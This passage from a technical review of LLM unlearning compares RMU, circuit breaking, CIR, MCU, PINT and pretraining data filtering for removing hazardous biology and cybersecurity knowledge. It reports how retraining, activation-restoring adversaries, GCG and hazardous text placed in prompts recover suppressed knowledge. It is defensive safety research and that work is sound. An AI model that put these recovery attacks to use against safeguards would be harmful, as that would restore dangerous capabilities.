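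| Zephyr-7B, negative reviews called positive (%) | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B, negative reviews called positive (%) | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 |

WMDP accuracy fell to 25–28.2% in all four cases, so the unlearning worked about as well as with a random direction. MMLU accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.6 points, at most 1.4 points more than with the random direction. Deleting the truth direction from hazardous activations had the reverse effect, lowering Zephyr-7B's TruthfulQA accuracy to 26.1%. Dang and colleagues report that they could also alter refusal, stereotyping, the language of the reply and how well the model followed instructions.

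Some side effects may be useful, such as a higher truthfulness score, but others are faults that neither WMDP nor MMLU would reveal, such as calling 45% of negative reviews positive. The random direction caused only small changes, so plain RMU probably avoids most of this problem. Methods that redirect harmful activations towards refusal or ignorance are at greater risk, because they could also make the model refuse or profess ignorance on unrelated subjects. This is an inference from the experiment, and the risk depends on how well the retain set covers those subjects.

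### Settings that move the trade-off

A developer can reduce many of these side effects by accepting weaker suppression. In RMU, the length of the target vector acts as the forget weight. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* varied this length at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and found that a longer target made the model more fragile when a forget-set term appeared in a harmless question. Accuracy on such questions fell by 30.2% with Adaptive RMU and by 19.0% with RMU.

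The choice of layer matters for the same reason, because deeper layers need a longer target, which increases fragility. The paper therefore recommends earlier layers. This reasoning doesn't extend to RR, because RR's loss sets no target length.

When Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B at intervals during RR training, attack success kept falling and refusals of harmless prompts kept rising. Stopping earlier gives a more helpful model that is easier to attack.

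Retain data can protect a particular region, but too much of it near the boundary also protects harmful text. Zou and colleagues saw a mild form of this with the refusals in RR's retain set. Lu and colleagues report a stronger one, in which training with 500 harmless examples near the boundary and no separation loss hardly lowered attack success. Their Llama-3 ablation shows no such collapse, so the safe amount probably differs between models. When they searched for the best setting with the separation loss, they settled on 500 examples for Llama-3-8B, 200 for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for Qwen2.5-14B.

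## Training changes that aim to remove knowledge more deeply

Retraining restores most of the knowledge that RMU and RR suppress, and both methods also damage harmless knowledge close to their target. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that both failures occur because updates aimed at hazardous facts mostly change representations that the model also uses for harmless text. In their account, training on related text then repairs those representations, which brings back the hazardous knowledge. Some other researchers blame the directions in which unlearning moves the activations, and others try to keep the model from learning the material at all.

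### Updates that hit shared representations

A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to follow "is" with an answer. Sondej and Yang compared the weight update that unlearns this fact in Llama-3.2-1B with the updates for other facts. By their measure, unlearning Paris disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself. It disrupted the German version of the Paris sentence only 54% as strongly, so the update affected a different fact in English more than the same fact in German.

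Sondej and Yang then made 50 unlearning runs and retrained each model. Retraining usually reversed the unlearning that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning before that point. They found this threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models. The threshold could help explain why Deeb and Roger found near-complete recovery, since Deeb and Roger allowed much more damage.

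Their method, CIR, changes how training computes each update. In a weight matrix, a token's update is the product of the activation coming in and the gradient coming back from the loss. CIR removes the common part of both vectors before multiplying them. It finds the common part with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Let $m$ be the average activation scaled to length one, and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the leading directions. CIR computes

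$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{clean} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

and treats the gradients in the same way. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well. The directions drift during training, so CIR recomputes them after each pass through the forget set.

In the earlier example, a hazardous text has the activation $(4, 3, 0)$ and a vaccine lesson has $(4, 0, 3)$. An ordinary update shifts the output on the lesson 64% as far as it shifts the output on the hazardous text. If CIR removes the shared first entry, the hazardous text's activation becomes $(0, 3, 0)$. An update built from this cleaned activation doesn't affect the lesson, because $(0, 3, 0) \cdot (4, 0, 3) = 0$, but it still affects the hazardous text, because $(0, 3, 0) \cdot (4, 3, 0) = 9$.

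Sondej and Yang also changed RR's forget loss, because the cosine similarity between the original and new activations can fall without removing any of the original. Suppose a feed-forward block's output is $(3, 4)$ and training adds $(40, -30)$ to it. The result, $(43, -26)$, has a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the original, but their dot product is still 25 because the original is still there in full. In their tests, the cosine loss tended to make activations longer, as Zou and colleagues had seen with RR. Their loss therefore minimises the dot product, again with a cut-off at zero. Applying it to the feed-forward blocks' outputs before they join the residual stream improved the trade-off between unlearning and disruption by 40%.

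### How CIR compares with circuit breaking

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP questions with short answers, 112 on biology and 165 on cybersecurity. The forget set contained three simple sentences per question. Sondej and Yang used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on four fifths of the facts and testing it on the rest.

They stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither circuit breaking nor gradient difference lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one point, so they let those two methods continue until the loss had risen by 3%. CIR still lowered accuracy after retraining by 80 times as much as the best baseline in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

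These ratios are so large partly because the baselines had almost no lasting effect. The percentages from one search over settings are easier to interpret. With training on layers 6 to 12 and no retain loss, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 57.2% with the circuit-breaking loss, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% with CIR and the new loss. This is a real improvement, but 37.4% is still well above what guessing would give.

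CIR takes less than three seconds of processor time per fact, but someone has to write down each hazardous fact. Sondej and Yang expect that full protection would require orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains, and that publishing such a collection would be a security risk.

CIR also assumes that common representations are irrelevant to the target. That assumption is reasonable for a rare fact about a virus, but not for a tendency such as deceptiveness, whose representations may appear across much of the training text. CIR is therefore better suited to unlearning specific facts than to RR's original purpose of preventing harmful output in general.

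### Directions that retraining restores first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes the fragility of unlearning to the directions in which it moves activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation in the forget set's activations. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and for training with LoRA.

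The paper derives this pattern from a simplified model of training. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the activations along direction $k$, $T$ the number of retraining steps, and $c$ a constant. The share of the change that retraining reverses is approximately

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 50 steps reverse over 99% of the change. They reverse about 5% for a direction with a hundredth of the variance. According to a companion theorem, ordinary unlearning makes its largest changes along the high-variance directions, which are the quickest to restore. Both results assume the network responds almost linearly to small weight changes. The recovery theorem also assumes the retraining text has much the same dominant directions as the forget set.

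Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average direction and the leading PCA directions from the activations before it calculates the forget loss. Changes along those directions then do little to lower the loss, so training mostly changes the activations along the minor directions. CIR cleans the update after the loss is calculated, so the two methods can be combined.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, after unlearning and after retraining on other facts. Accuracy here is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. Sondej and Yang introduced the dot-product loss.

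| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 |
| RMU and MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 49.3 |
| RMU and CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 64.1 |
| RMU, CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 64.7 |
| Dot-product loss | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 |
| Dot-product loss and MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.4 |
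| Dot-product loss and CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Dot-product loss, CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 |

These results from a separate group support CIR. MCU alone lowered accuracy after retraining by only 0.7 to 3.8 points. This counts somewhat against the theory, because avoiding changes along dominant directions should have helped more if they were the main reason for the fragility. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy by a further 3.3 to 8.1 points.

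A control experiment gives the theory better support. Using the dot-product loss with CIR, the researchers removed the same number of directions from the loss each time but varied which ones. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9% for middle-ranked ones and 37.6% for random ones. This suggests that the choice of directions matters, at least when CIR is used.

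Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, was a better addition than MCU in cybersecurity but a worse one in biology. Combined with CIR and the dot-product loss, SAM brought cybersecurity accuracy after retraining down to 28.5%, compared with 31.6% for MCU. In biology, accuracy was 31.4% with SAM and 26.4% with MCU.

### An adversary that targets the representations

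MCU works by changing internal activations, so the paper also tested an attacker who tries to restore them directly. This attacker has the unlearned model, the original model and four fifths of the forget set, and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations.

| Accuracy before → after the attack (%) | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2 → 58.6 | 35.1 → 64.7 |
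| Dot-product loss and CIR | 19.1 → 35.8 | 20.5 → 31.8 |
| Dot-product loss, CIR and MCU | 25.8 → 28.7 | 23.9 → 28.0 |

Anyone who already had the original model would not need to do this, so the test is more useful for diagnosis than for simulating a realistic threat. After gradient ascent, restoring the activations on some facts recovered almost everything the model had lost on the others. It recovered 11 to 17 points with the dot-product loss and CIR, and only 3 to 4 points when MCU was added.

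MCU's resistance is encouraging, but it isn't yet evidence of removal. A method can pass a test on held-out facts by hiding each fact separately, and CIR and MCU could pass this way because both are designed to act on what is specific to each fact. The theory behind MCU predicts this, because minor directions encode details of individual texts, so the updates from an attacker's training examples conflict and largely cancel out. Researchers could distinguish separate hiding from removal by retraining the model on the tested facts themselves and checking whether it learns them faster than a model that never knew them.

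### Breaking only the link to the next token

PINT, the method from *Forget What Comes Next*, removes only the information about the next token in the model's final activations. It trains the model until its final activations on the forget set are statistically independent of the next token, while keeping those on the retain set close to their original values.

Its forget loss is a standard measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For $m$ positions in the forget set, it is

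$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}$$

Here $K_{ij}$ measures how similar the activations at positions $i$ and $j$ are. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. $\tilde{L}_{ij}$ starts as 1 if the tokens after positions $i$ and $j$ are the same and 0 otherwise, and is then shifted so that every row and column averages zero.

Suppose the next token is "florist" at two positions and "doctor" at two others. Then $\tilde{L}_{ij}$ is 0.5 when positions $i$ and $j$ have the same next token and $-0.5$ otherwise. If the activations form two distant clusters, one for each token, the HSIC is 0.25. It is 0 if all four activations collapse to one point, which is the goal of RMU, but also if they form two clusters that each contain one "florist" position and one "doctor" position. In the second case, the activations can still carry other information,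 such as which person the text is about.

The paper tested this difference on 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major. The model had to forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep the majors. Both methods brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing. RMU also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. PINT also worked on Llama-3-70B, a much larger model than most of these studies use. It lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, and on MMLU by only 0.2 points.

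A theorem in the paper shows that the share of tokens in the forgotten text that the model still predicts correctly can exceed the share expected from guessing by at most $C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$, where $C$ depends on how complicated the model's predictions are as a function of its activations. The bound does not cover what the model could predict after retraining.

Evidence about what knowledge remains inside the model is weaker. Linear probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT's activations than from those of six other methods, but they can miss information that a more flexible probe would find. In tests on Zephyr-7B's hazardous knowledge, PINT, like RMU, changed weights in only three of the 32 layers and left the other 29 unchanged.

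Even if a model's representations were completely independent of the right answers, the model could still relearn those answers quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a model whose representation is the same for every input and so contains no information about the right answers. The model relearns them in a single training step, because the underlying features are intact and training responds to them as strongly as before. This artificial example doesn't show that PINT is easy to reverse, but it does mean that showing PINT is hard to reverse would require a retraining test.

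### Models that never read the material

Methods for removing hazardous knowledge can be compared with a model that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to building such a model in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. The strict version of their filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, they used a milder version, in which a small classifier selected which of such documents to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

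"Deep Ignorance" measured the remaining knowledge more carefully than most earlier studies. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the paper excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing.

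For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without LAT. The LAT adversary perturbed the same six layers that circuit breaking acted on. Before retraining, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions and when the prompt included example questions with answers. Filtering did better when the model rated each answer separately, and against a version of GCG. Adding LAT made little difference overall, though it helped against some prompt attacks.

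O'Brien and colleagues then retrained each model on up to 305 million tokens of papers related to hazardous biology, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than those with circuit breaking, with or without LAT, and the researchers estimate that the advantage over earlier post-training methods is more than tenfold. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking in both versions but did not raise the filtered models' scores at all. Wikipedia text can restore suppressed knowledge, but it can hardly teach a model specialised virology it never learned.

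The protection is modest in absolute terms, since the longest retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions, for example, cost more than $200,000 to create.

### A dispute over the retraining advantage

Rosati and colleagues dispute that the slow relearning comes from missing knowledge. Rescaling a network's weights can leave every output unchanged but alter how fast the network learns. They rescaled the released models in this way and retrained them on WMDP biology for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions without rescaling and 69.3% with it, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude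 that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering.

That conclusion seems too strong. A model can memorise the questions it trains on whether or not it knew the subject, so accuracy on held-out questions is the better test of recovered knowledge. On those questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, though the difference is uncertain because each had only three runs. The experiment also does not affect the Wikipedia result. It does confirm that relearning speed alone is a poor measure of removal.

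*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found filtering harder to undo than RMU, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many retraining tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing the removal of individual medical tokens took 13 times as many as undoing RMU. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as models grew.

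### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can also suppress a subject while the model is still forming its representations. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of the removed documents for one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps. They counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be retrained on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

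| Model with 1 billion parameters | Retraining tokens (millions) | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model (113 million parameters) to 20 times in the largest. The same crude loss that severely damages a finished model did only limited harm here, perhaps because ordinary training could repair the damage between steps.

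The model learns medicine more slowly than one that has read little about it, so the effect goes beyond removing knowledge. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. On medical exam questions, the model's advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer retraining run.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering can't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An attacker could supply such text through a search tool, though someone who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model.

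Circuit breaking covers this gap because it reacts to hazardous text wherever it comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking, with or without LAT, resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination was also more robust than filtering alone to example questions in the prompt and to perturbed activations, but it added little or no resistance to retraining. When an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed.

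Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests from almost any text.
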